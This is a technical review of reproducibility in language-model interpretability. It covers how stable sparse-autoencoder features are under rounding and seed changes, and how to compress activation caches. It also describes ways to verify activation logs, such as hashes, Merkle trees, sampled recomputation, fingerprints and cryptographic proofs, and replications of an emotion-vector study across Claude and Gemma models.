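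The losses also appear in a test that doesn't rely on correlation. Yeung removed 300 features from GPT-2's activations, one at a time, and compared the effect on next-token predictions with the effect of removing each feature's best match. The effects were closely aligned for 68% of features after fp16 rounding and 23% after a change of seed.

Reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, would not have revealed the problem. The SAEs left between 13.55% and 13.61% of the variance unexplained for the fp16 cache and every compressed format above the seed floor. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations equally well with quite different features.

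Features that appear under several seeds are much more robust to rounding. Yeung found that 774 of the 4,860 features also appeared in the SAEs trained with two other seeds. Rounding to fp16 kept 95.7% of these, compared with 54.0% of the rest. A paper that names an individual feature would be easier to check if it reported whether the feature appears under other seeds.

These experiments have several limits:

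- They cover two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, and only their residual streams.
- The main GPT-2 runs used 33 million training tokens, counting repeats, and the longest used 328 million. Lieberum and colleagues used at least four billion per SAE. In the longest runs, the seed floor rose to 42.3% while the fp16 cache kept 50.6%, so rounding cost nearly as much agreement as a new seed.
- Most results are for TopK SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in Gemma Scope, fp16 rounding kept 26.4% of features against a floor of about 24%.
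- Yeung did not report rebuilding a cache on different hardware. The closest tests, the random noise and the bf16 run, suggest that an SAE retrained on a rebuilt cache would keep roughly 50% to 66% of its features in the main GPT-2 setting.

Even the original cache may not be enough to reproduce the same SAE. Yeung got identical SAEs by repeating a run on the same kind of machine, an Apple M5 or an Nvidia A100. Training on a different machine can introduce rounding differences, starting at the first step. A reader who needs the same features should ask for the SAE's weights.

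### Compressing a cache to four bits

Yeung's table includes two 4-bit formats of the same size, but the simple one kept far fewer features than the other. Four bits can represent only 16 values. The simple format uses one scale for each token's vector, based on the largest number in it. Suppose that number is 100 and most of the others are around 2. With seven steps on either side of zero, each step is about 14, so the numbers around 2 are rounded to zero.

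Rounding can erase much of an activation vector, because language models often have a few coordinates with very large values. The standardised format subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation before rounding, so coordinates with small values get their share of the available rounding steps. On GPT-2, standardising raised the proportion of features kept, from below the seed floor to well above it.

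The improvement was larger on the second model, Pythia-1.4B. At layer 16, the simple format kept 0.8% of features, against a floor of 18.4%. A version that standardised and then rotated the coordinates kept 26.1%. The rotation made no measurable difference on GPT-2, so standardising probably accounts for most of the gain.

Standardised 4-bit storage takes about an eighth of the space of fp32. If that held for Gemma 2 9B, the 115 TB cache for one site and layer would shrink to about 15 TB. A cache already stored in 16 bits would shrink only by a factor of four. Authors who publish a compressed cache should include the averages and standard deviations, because readers need them to recover the original scale.

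Reducing the number of coordinates did much more harm. Yeung kept only the 256 directions along which GPT-2's 768-number vectors varied most. These reduced vectors took up more space than either 4-bit format, but an SAE trained on them kept 7.8% of the original features.

### Why a new seed gives different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

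Training more SAEs did not uncover a complete set of features. After nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no match in any of the others. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased as the SAEs got larger. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many solutions that training can reach.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features appeared in nearly every run, and about 10% appeared in almost none. Training on ten billion tokens instead of one billion reduced the share that appeared in almost none only to about 8%.

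The figures of 23%, 42% and 75% come from different tests. Yeung compared what activates each feature, Paulo and Belrose compared both encoder and decoder directions, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The SAEs also differed in size and training length. With a criterion similar to Paulo and Belrose's, Yeung's floor rises from 23.0% to 30.6%.

Features are unstable partly because SAEs can describe the same region of activation space in more than one way. For example, two SAEs can cover the same plane with different pairs of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE, taken together, span a similar subspace to those of another. In artificial data where 20 true features lay in one plane, the SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features.

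This explains only part of what Yeung observed. If the retrained SAE had merely divided up each lost feature differently, a combination of a few of its features should reproduce the lost one. But combinations of four recovered only 12% to 15% of the lost features in most tests. As a group, the lost features still covered much the same subspace as the new SAE's unmatched features. A claim about a subspace may therefore still hold after retraining even if a claim about one of its features does not.

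A convincing label isn't evidence that a feature will reappear in another SAE. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its label predicted its activity well, but the closest feature in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of these features got good label scores, although few reappeared with another seed.

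It is less clear whether the unstable features matter to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from GPT-2 damaged its predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Delisle and Tan found the opposite in half of their models. Authors therefore need to test stability in the model they are studying.

The type of SAE also affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older design, which penalises large coefficients instead of fixing the number of active features, had almost no unstable features. But it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features.

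Released collections of SAEs can also look more consistent than independently trained SAEs would. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between features in different layers may come partly from shared starting weights.

### When the extraction settings differ too

The differences described so far are for a reader who knows how the authors extracted the activations. A reader working from a short description in a paper may have to guess several settings, and the results can then disagree almost completely.

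Jeong tested this with emotion vectors from Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The models wrote stories about different emotions, and Jeong averaged the activations to get a vector for each emotion. Jeong calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors and used rank correlation to check whether two extraction procedures ranked the pairs in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

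When two procedures were applied to the same model, their results had a correlation of 0.019 for Mistral and 0.033 for Llama. The procedures differed in eight settings: the number of prompts, the number of stories, whether the model chose words randomly, the maximum length, the token position, the layer, the chat formatting and the baseline subtracted from each vector. By comparison, when Jeong used one fixed procedure on written passages, the results from five models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 with one another.

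The near-zero correlations don't show which setting matters most, because all eight changed together. Precision may have changed too. For one of the two procedures, the paper's text gives 8-bit, while a figure caption gives 16-bit.

In a separate comparison that changed only the model's precision, from 16-bit to 8-bit, the correlations were 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama. Each version wrote its own stories, so some of the difference between versions may come from the text. Running both versions on one saved set of stories would separate the effect of precision from the effect of the text.

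Even careful descriptions can leave settings unclear. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes using ten stories per emotion, rotated across five prompts. Jeong's later paper describes the same procedure as using 50 stories per emotion, ten from each prompt. The extraction code and the stories would show how many were used.

### Which results survive a rebuild

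If the settings match, scores from a fixed probe should change very little. For a direction $u$ of length one and a rounding error $\delta$ in the activation, the change in the score is limited by the size of the error:

$$|u \cdot (h+\delta) - u \cdot h| \leq \lVert\delta\rVert$$

Suppose an activation has length 60 and a rebuild changes it by 1%, or 0.6. The score can move by at most 0.6, but if the error points in a random direction in 4,096-dimensional space, the typical change is only about 0.01. Decisions will change only for examples with scores very close to the threshold.

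Difference-of-means directions also change very little under compression, because averaging cancels much of the error. Yeung computed them for movie-review sentiment and news topics. The directions from the fp16 cache had a cosine similarity of 1.0000 with the originals, and those from the standardised and rotated 4-bit cache had a similarity of at least 0.9999.

Refitted probes keep their accuracy more reliably than their exact direction. With the same 4-bit format, accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points, while cosine similarity with the original probe fell to 0.95 for sentiment and 0.97 for topics. Refitting on a different sample of the original data changed the direction more, with similarities of about 0.80 and 0.77. The simple 4-bit format lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, so a badly compressed cache can still give misleading results.

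| Result to check | What to expect from a rebuilt cache | What authors should release |
|---|---|---|
| Averages and difference-of-means directions | Almost no change | Text, code and settings |
| Scores from a fixed probe or SAE | Very small changes, with a few different decisions near a threshold | The probe or SAE, and any threshold |
| Accuracy of a refitted probe | Little change | Labels and data splits |
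| A retrained SAE's reconstruction error | Little change | Training code and settings |
| An SAE feature found under several seeds | Usually a close match | The SAE's weights and the matches across seeds |
| Any other individual SAE feature | Often no close match | The SAE's weights |
| Activations from generated text | Possibly different text, and so different activations | The generated tokens |
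| The hash of a cache file | A mismatch after any rounding difference | The original file |

The last row affects releases like Yang's, which gives hashes for files that readers are supposed to regenerate. A matching hash would be strong evidence of an exact rebuild, but a reader with a different GPU could follow every instruction and still get a different hash. Also publishing a few of the original vectors would let readers measure how far their vectors are from the originals.

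## How can a reader tell that a log came from the stated activations?

A reader who has only a derived log has to trust that the activations came from running the stated model and that the log was computed from those activations. Authors can offer evidence of both without releasing all the activations, but a published hash alone isn't evidence of either.

### What a published hash proves

A standard hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Yang published hashes of the withheld activation files. If Yang later sends one of these files to another researcher, a matching hash will show that the file hasn't changed since Yang published the hash.

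A matching hash doesn't show that the file was correct. When Yen's program added the start-of-text token twice, the faulty activations would still have had a valid hash. A match also doesn't show that the log came from that file, because an author could hash a real cache and then publish scores from another layer, or invented scores.

Yang's workflow also checks the hashes of its input files before every formal run, which guards against using the wrong version. In one experiment, separate audit programs that share no fitting or scoring code with the originals refitted all 75 one-step maps. But an outsider can't repeat an audit that needs the withheld files, so they have to trust its report.

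A rebuilt cache will rarely match a published hash, since any rounding difference changes the hash. In *DiFR*, a paper on checking which model a provider ran, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) expect statistical comparison to be necessary unless both sides use the same hardware and software, with kernels whose results don't depend on batch size.

### Committing to a cache before the analysis

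A reader can't tell from a hash published with the paper whether the authors altered the cache after seeing their results. The authors can rule this out by publishing the hash before the analysis, somewhere that records a date they can't change. They should also say how many caches they made and which one they will analyse, since otherwise they could hash ten and report the one with the best results.

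A single hash has a practical drawback, which is that checking it takes the whole file. A Merkle tree lets authors reveal one record at a time:

1. The authors make a record for each example, containing its identifier, token ids, activation and score. They add a random number to each record and hash it.
2. They join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then repeat this until one hash, the root, remains. They publish the root.
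3. When a reader asks for a particular record, they send it with its random number and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree.
4. The reader recomputes the hashes up to the root. If the result matches, the record was in the original cache.

For a million records, step 3 takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The random number stops a reader from building the record for a suspected text and comparing its hash with the neighbouring hashes.

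Each record holds an activation and a score, so the reader can apply the published probe to the activation and check whether it gives that score. This checks the second step, from cache to log, without running the model. The scores must go into the tree before anyone knows which records readers will request.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) use a Merkle tree for all the activations a model computes on one input, so that a customer can check a provider's answer. They first considered opening random neurons and recomputing each from its inputs. This test was weak because a substitute model's activations could typically be distinguished from the original model's only in late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass.

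Their protocol instead starts from a random output neuron. The customer recomputes its value from all the neurons that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and repeats the check back to the model's input. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this detected every substitute that behaved very differently. Several attempts to forge the numbers also failed, although a better forgery might still succeed. Committing and opening take milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes.

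An auditor could start from a score in the research log and trace it back through the activation to the text. Checking arbitrary parts of the cache instead could miss an error that affects only the layer the probe reads.

### Recomputing a random sample

To check that the activation in an opened record came from the stated model, someone with the model and the text has to recompute the activation, because the record alone doesn't show this.

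Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe such a check in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They study whether a model reuses one internal representation for several later tasks, which requires saving activations before the prompt reveals the task. Their protocol hashes the exact text, the token ids, the layer, the position, the number format and the saved activation. A script then recomputes a random subset of the activations, which should agree with the cache "within a declared numerical tolerance". A tolerance makes sense for activations because they need only be close, whereas text and token ids should match exactly.

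It is unclear whether the check was run. One appendix describes what a verification script "should" do, while another describes a script that reruns a random subset, as if it were part of the pipeline. Neither gives the tolerance, the number of records or a result, so neither is evidence that the cache passed.

The number of records to check follows from a short calculation. If a fraction $f$ of the records is wrong, one random check misses the problem with probability $1-f$, and $k$ independent checks find at least one wrong record with probability

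$$1-(1-f)^k$$

| Share of records that are wrong | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | more than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

Checking 300 records is about as informative for a log of a million as for a log of ten thousand. If the log is small, such as Schwarz's 140 matched requests, an auditor with access to the text could check all of it.

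Sampling works best for finding setup mistakes. A wrong layer or an extra start token affects nearly every record, so a few checks will find it. Sampling will probably miss a few altered records in a large log, which can matter if the result depends on rare examples.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a wrong record. If it detects only half of them, $f$ is effectively halved, and 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one wrong record when 1% are wrong. If rounding pushes one correct record in a thousand over the tolerance, 300 checks will raise at least one false alarm in 26% of audits. Authors can choose the tolerance by recomputing some texts on a second GPU and with a second library, then setting it above the differences they see. They should also confirm that vectors from the neighbouring layer differ by more than the tolerance.

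The authors must not choose the sample. If they derive it from the root of the Merkle tree, they can still influence it, even though nobody can predict the root. Authors with a 1% error rate could change one of the random numbers, get a new root and a new sample, and repeat this until a sample passes. Each attempt passes 300 checks about 5% of the time, so they would need about 20 attempts. Selecting the sample with a public random number drawn after they publish the root prevents this.

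Opening 300 records from the truth-probe study would require sending about 5 MB of activations. If the text is private, those records should go only to a trusted auditor.

### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

Customers who rent open models similarly want to know whether they are getting the advertised model or a cheaper, compressed one. Researchers have developed activation fingerprints to check this. The provider saves a small summary of the activations, and a checker with the same weights runs the text again and compares the new activations with the summary.

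*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. When Ong and colleagues recomputed activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent, which is the part of a stored number that gives its scale, matched exactly for 99.5% of the top 128 values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

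To save space, each fingerprint stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through the 128 positions and values. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes per token for the full vectors at 16-bit precision. At the same rate, fingerprints for the eight billion tokens behind one of the Gemma 2 9B caches would take 64 GB instead of 115 TB.

The checker rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Across different GPUs and attention kernels, runs with the stated model and prompt had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

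Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses, but they chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same results, so the true false-alarm rate may be higher. They also found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs, and expect slight fine-tuning to be harder to detect.

Activation-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, multiplies each activation $a$ by a random matrix $P$ with a few rows, often between 2 and 32. The checker computes a new activation $\hat a$ and measures

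$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between the activations usually gives a large $d$. Karvonen and colleagues set the cutoff using honest runs on different GPUs, allowing a 1% false-alarm rate. With that limit, two tokens were enough for almost perfect detection of a model compressed to four bits (an AUROC above 0.999).

Subtler changes take more data to detect. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well the method detects a KV cache stored in 8 bits. To reach an AUROC of 0.9999, it needed an average of 0.375 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B, where only some tokens get a fingerprint, and 30 bytes per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the provider and checker on different types of GPU. TOPLOC needed 0.75 and 54 bytes per token in the same two tests.

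These methods would need to be adapted for research logs. TOPLOC uses the last hidden layer, so it would miss a mistake in copying vectors from layer 12. The fingerprint has to come from the layer, site and token position that the study used. The cutoff also has to be set from new honest runs with the software that interpretability researchers use. In a related test that compares the model's chosen tokens, Hugging Face's version of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed from the reference about as much as a run with an 8-bit KV cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face version out of their main set of honest runs.

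A provider who cheats to avoid the expense of running the correct model gains nothing by faking a fingerprint, because that requires running the model anyway. A researcher who invents scores has a different motive, and can run the correct model once and publish real fingerprints beside the invented scores. A reader therefore also has to apply the probe to the rebuilt activation and compare the result with the published score.

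If a linear probe is released, its scores already serve as a fingerprint, with one number per example. Extra random projections would help mainly when the scores don't match, because readers could use them to tell whether the activations or the later calculation had changed. They would also help when authors publish only labels or withhold the probe. If the text is private, publishing a fingerprint for every token carries the same risk as publishing any other per-token projections.

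Fingerprints also can't show that the model wrote the text, because someone could write a response by hand, run it through the model and save real activations. Token-DiFR, from the same paper, checks this by repeating the model's random choice of each token with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens normally match, so publishing the seed and sampling settings makes a log of generated responses much easier to check.

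### Cryptographic proofs

Checks that recompute activations need the model's weights. A cryptographic proof lets a reader without the weights confirm that a model matching a published commitment produced a given output. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, so outsiders could use one to check studies of closed models.

Proving that a model produced a given output has become much faster. In 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that an older system, zkLLM, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, assuming a separate proof for every token. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is 135 MiB, and a reader can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

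Sable is not zero-knowledge, so it suits open models. Its proofs cover an integer version of the model, because ordinary rounding makes exact proofs impractical. The integer version picks the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions. The proof would apply to a log only if researchers extracted their activations from the integer version.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. By default, each proof checks only the single token predicted after a window of 1,024 tokens. A reader would still have to trust that the committed weights belong to the model named in the paper.

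Both systems prove a model's outputs, so proving a probe's score would mean adding the probe to the computation. This should add little work because the probe is tiny compared with the model. At Sable's rate, proofs for a study with 20,000 tokens of text would cost about 30 cents if several sentences could share a proof. Proofs for the eight billion tokens used to train a large SAE would cost about $125,000 and take one GPU nearly six years, not counting any proof of the training itself.

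### What interpretability papers use now

Among the interpretability studies described so far, Yang used hashes and Yeung recomputed part of a cache. None published an activation fingerprint, a cryptographic proof of its scores, or a Merkle tree that lets outsiders request single records.

Fingerprints are the closest of these to practical use because Karvonen and colleagues have released code for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Merkle trees and random samples need only ordinary hashing software and, for open models, a short rerun. Proofs would need new engineering to cover internal activations.

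## What happened when others tried to reproduce published results?

Committing to a cache, or opening records from it, requires the authors' cooperation. Without it, outsiders can still repeat a study on a model they can run themselves. One of the most detailed attempts was based on a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed Anthropic model.

In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues ran 205,200 short stories through Claude. Each story was about a character feeling one of 171 emotions, and the researchers computed one vector per emotion from the activations. The vectors varied most along valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and second most along arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. Human ratings of emotion words show the same two dimensions.

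In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated this part of the study on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google has not trained to act as an assistant. Hollowell left out the steering experiments, in which Sofroniew and colleagues pushed Claude's activations along an emotion vector and observed changes in its behaviour.

### What the original study left out

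Sofroniew and colleagues published the emotion words, the 100 story topics, the prompts and the members of ten emotion families. They did not publish the stories, the code or the emotionally neutral dialogues they used to clean the vectors. Hollowell adds that the values behind two of their figures are unpublished. Anyone with the emotion vectors could calculate those values, so the vectors and the activations behind them can't be public either. A set of 171 vectors as wide as Gemma's takes up about 3 MB, so size is not the reason for withholding the emotion vectors, but releasing them would reveal the width of a closed model.

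The published description was detailed enough to follow for most of the calculation. For each story, the researchers average the residual-stream vectors from the 50th token onward. Let $\bar h_e$ be the average of the results over all stories about emotion $e$. The raw emotion vector is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k$$

The researchers then run the neutral dialogues through the model and find the directions $p_1, p_2, \dots$ along which those activations vary most. They take enough directions to cover half of the variance and subtract each emotion vector's component along them:

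$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_i (p_i \cdot v_e)\,p_i$$

This removes differences unrelated to emotion, such as formatting. Hollowell had to replace the missing data and decide how to carry out several steps that the original describes only loosely.

| Part of the study | What the original gives | What Hollowell did |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Topics, emotions and prompt | Generated 205,200 new ones with the same Claude model |
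| Neutral dialogues | Topics and prompt | Generated 500 |
| Layer | "About two-thirds" of the way through | Layer 31 of 46, counting from zero |
| Cleaning across layers | Not stated | Cleaned each layer separately |
| Comparison with human ratings | Not fully specified | Found the main directions from all 171 emotions, then used the 45 with ratings |
| Words that each vector promotes | No mention of normalising the vector first | Did not normalise it |

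The last choice, whether to normalise first, affects the results. Multiplying an emotion vector by Gemma's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top tokens should be related to the emotion. Without normalisation, the top five tokens for "guilty" included "guilt". When Hollowell applied the model's final normalisation step before multiplying, "guilt" fell out of the top five, and several other lists filled up with word fragments. Someone who had guessed that this step was needed might have reported that the result failed to replicate.

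Hollowell did not adjust any of the inherited settings to make Gemma agree with Claude. This matters because Jeong had found almost no agreement between two extraction procedures applied to the same model. Hollowell, the only coder, read 300 of the new stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion.

### Which results matched

The two models gave similar numbers:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | 95% interval for Gemma |
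|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first direction | about 27% | 26.7% | |
| Variance along the second direction | about 14% | 13.4% | |
| Correlation of the first with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.85 |
| Correlation of the second with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.80 |

Both of Claude's correlations fall inside Gemma's intervals, which are wide because only 45 of the emotions have ratings. The gap between 0.72 and 0.81 could therefore be due to chance. Hollowell suggests it could instead come from the most pleasant emotions, which form a separate group at one end of the original's scatter plot but not of Gemma's. Such a group can raise a correlation. With a file of the 45 pairs of values, anyone could remove the group and recalculate, but the original gives only the plot.

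The agreement on variance is also less exact than it looks. According to Hollowell, one caption in the original gives 26% and 15% for the two directions, while the labels on several figures give 27% and 14%.

The emotion families matched fairly well. Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten groups and compared them with the published groups for Claude using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.66 over 50 random starting points for the sorting program. The 50 Gemma groupings had an average index of only 0.69 with one another, so they agreed with Claude's almost as well as with one another. Hollowell could make this comparison because Sofroniew and colleagues had published the full list of members, a derived log of 171 lines.

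Arousal has the closest match in the table, but Hollowell does not count it as replicated because each direction also had to remain stable when the number of emotions or the layer changed. With random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved away from the second direction in two out of three cases, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The correlation also varies by layer, from 0.47 at layer 17 to −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31, and is consistently positive only from layer 27 onward.

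Claude might fail this test too, since Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that arousal falls on a mixture of the second and third directions, depending on the layer. The verdict on arousal therefore reflects a stricter standard more than a conflict between the two studies. Hollowell set no numerical thresholds for success in advance, so another researcher could reasonably have counted the same results as a replication.

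### What a second model can show about the first

The match is good evidence that this arrangement of emotions is not unique to Claude. It also makes it less likely that a bug in Anthropic's code caused the original result, since Hollowell's code would then have had to produce the same pattern by accident.

Hollowell's results on Gemma can't confirm any particular number for Claude. If Sofroniew and colleagues had accidentally taken their vectors from a slightly different layer, the Gemma results would be the same. They would probably be similar even if Hollowell had made that mistake, because the pattern of similarities between Gemma's emotion vectors barely changes from layer 27 to layer 34.

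A mismatch would have been harder to interpret. Gemma and Claude differ in developer, design and training, and the two studies used different stories and dialogues. Hollowell accepts that the effects of the model can't be separated from those of the new data and code. With the original stories, a reader could at least have ruled out one of these causes.

Both studies could also share an artefact, because Claude wrote the stories in both. Hollowell tested how much of the pattern comes from the words alone by building emotion vectors from Gemma's starting vector for each token in the stories, before any layer has run. The correlation of these vectors with human valence ratings was already 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. Some of the agreement between the models may therefore come from Claude's vocabulary for pleasant and unpleasant scenes. Vocabulary explains less of the result for arousal,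 where the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so most of it depends on computation in the layers.

### What the replication released

Hollowell published much more than Sofroniew and colleagues had. The main file contains the 171 vectors at all 46 layers, before and after cleaning, and takes up about 290 MB. Readers can use it without a GPU to repeat the comparison with human ratings and the sorting into families. The averaged activations for every story and layer would take about 174 GB. This release did not include them, so readers of the September paper couldn't test whether the results depend on a few unusual stories or on skipping the first 50 tokens.

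The vectors' licence did not prevent their release. Hollowell treats the vectors as derivatives of Gemma and publishes them on the page *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, with Google's terms and use restrictions attached. The matrix that turns vectors into token scores is part of Gemma's own weights, so instead of including it, the page provides a script that extracts it from the model.

For the stories, too, only the prompt, the design and the generation scripts are available. Generation is random, so a reader who uses these gets different stories. Hollowell directs readers to the vector file for exact reproduction.

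Another part of the study measured the emotion vectors on 47,274 ordinary documents from four public collections. One of these, LMSYS-Chat-1M, does not allow redistribution, so Hollowell released a hash of the documents and the program that assembles them, but did not record which versions of the collections the program used. If a collection has since changed, a reader who runs the same program will get documents that don't match the hash.

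#### Token ids in a file without text

To make some of the figures reproducible, Hollowell also released scores for individual tokens in the 723 documents (831,703 tokens) where the emotion vectors were most active. Hollowell deleted every field of readable text from the file and says that only someone who has rebuilt the document set can recover the words.

The paper's description of the file contradicts this, because it lists token ids among the remaining contents, and Gemma's tokeniser can decode them. Hollowell also lists a vocabulary map, which pairs ids with tokens, among the metadata released for another analysis. If the file matches its description, it contains the complete text of all 723 documents. A program checked the file for readable-text fields, but token ids are integers and would pass that check.

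The documents come from public collections, so the main concern is licence terms, not privacy. Deleting the ids might not be enough to hide the text, because one of the analyses uses each token's scores along all 171 vectors. An attacker with Gemma's weights could run SipIt's test on these scores, and that many per token would probably leave only one candidate. Nobody has tested this on Hollowell's file. A safer version would keep only the scores needed for the figures and look up the words in a document set the reader has rebuilt.

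#### One missing number per token

Hollowell's token file also lacks the length of each activation vector, though it includes the projections. Some of the original's analyses need these lengths to compare individual tokens by cosine similarity, so those analyses have not been repeated on Gemma.

Saving the lengths would have taken about 3 MB for the 723 documents, or 100 MB for all 25.1 million tokens in the document set. Saving every token's score along all 171 vectors would have taken about 17 GB, compared with 460 GB for the activations at layer 31. Such numbers are easiest to save during the original run, before anyone knows which analyses will follow.

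Hollowell says someone has to run the model again to fill this gap. The token ids would help here too, because a reader could run Gemma on the ids in the file and calculate the lengths for those 723 documents without rebuilding the rest of the set.

Another analysis failed for a different reason. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the right emotion vector responds to a described situation. In Hollowell's version, the highest-scoring vector was wrong for all 12 situations. Subtracting each vector's average score put the right emotion in the top 15 every time, but Hollowell introduced this correction after seeing the failure and does not count the improvement as a result. The release includes this test's raw activations at every layer, so others can try a scoring rule chosen in advance. If each situation has one vector per layer, those activations would total about 10 MB.

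### The audit by an AI model

Before submitting the paper, Hollowell gave the released files to a new session of Claude Opus 4.8, with none of the reasoning from the sessions that had produced the analysis. Hollowell instructed the model to try to refute each headline number by recalculating it. Every number that the model could compute from the files matched the paper. The release includes the instructions and the model's full report.

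Like any reproduction from derived logs, the audit could not catch an earlier error, such as a mistake in running Gemma on the stories.

Hollowell lists three groups of results that the audit did not cover:

- The words that each vector promotes, because this calculation needs Gemma's weights.
- How often an emotion vector is most active on the emotion's own name. This happened in 9 of the 148 top documents that contain the name, or 6.1%.
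- A control with 200 random directions, which were most active on numbers, punctuation, spaces or function words 66% of the time.

Hollowell left out the last two because the auditor did not have the documents' text. The token ids would have been enough to check the 6.1%. The audit did confirm that 90 of the 171 emotion vectors are most active on a number, punctuation mark, space or function word. Recalculating that figure required knowing what those tokens were, which is further evidence that the released files reveal some of the text.

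The control changes how to interpret the 90, or 53%, because the figure for random directions was 66%. This suggests that extreme scores tend to fall on such tokens whatever the direction, and somewhat less so for emotion vectors. A reader with only the audited results would lack this comparison and might conclude from the 53% that emotion vectors often respond to something other than emotion. As with Yen's random directions, checking the comparison requires the activations.

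### The same study on six models

In October 2026, a month after the replication, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same method to Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each size comes in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Hollowell registered the main predictions before collecting the data.

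It first re-extracted the base 27B model's vectors at layer 31. In all 24 checks, the new vectors matched the earlier ones to about one part in a billion. The reproduction was successful but limited, because the same researcher used the same stories and a closely related program.

Valence was stable across the six models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.78. Arousal varied much more:

| Model | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
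|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2B instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 9B base | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 9B instruction-tuned | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 27B base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 27B instruction-tuned | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The base 27B model used in the first study has the highest arousal correlation of the six models, so its close match with Claude's 0.66 was partly due to the choice of model. The instruction-tuned 27B model is a more natural comparison because Claude has also had assistant training. Its arousal correlation is 0.58, and its valence correlation is closer to Claude's than the base model's is. These differences between the base and tuned models are smaller than the threshold Hollowell had set in advance for a meaningful change.

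The two papers also use different criteria for arousal. The first did not count it as replicated because it was unstable. The second defines the shared pattern as including "a weaker and more variable arousal axis" and requires only that the correlation be statistically significant and lower than the one for valence. All six models pass, including the one with a correlation of 0.36. Someone who compared the papers' conclusions but not their criteria could think the evidence on arousal had improved.

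The six models' emotion vectors are closely related. Hollowell fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to another's using four fifths of the emotions, then used it to predict the rest. The typical predicted vector was closer to the correct emotion's vector than to any of the other 170. When the vectors were built from token embeddings, before any layer had run, the maps identified every held-out emotion correctly in all 30 ordered pairs of models. Every model was given the same stories, so the shared text alone could produce such close agreement.

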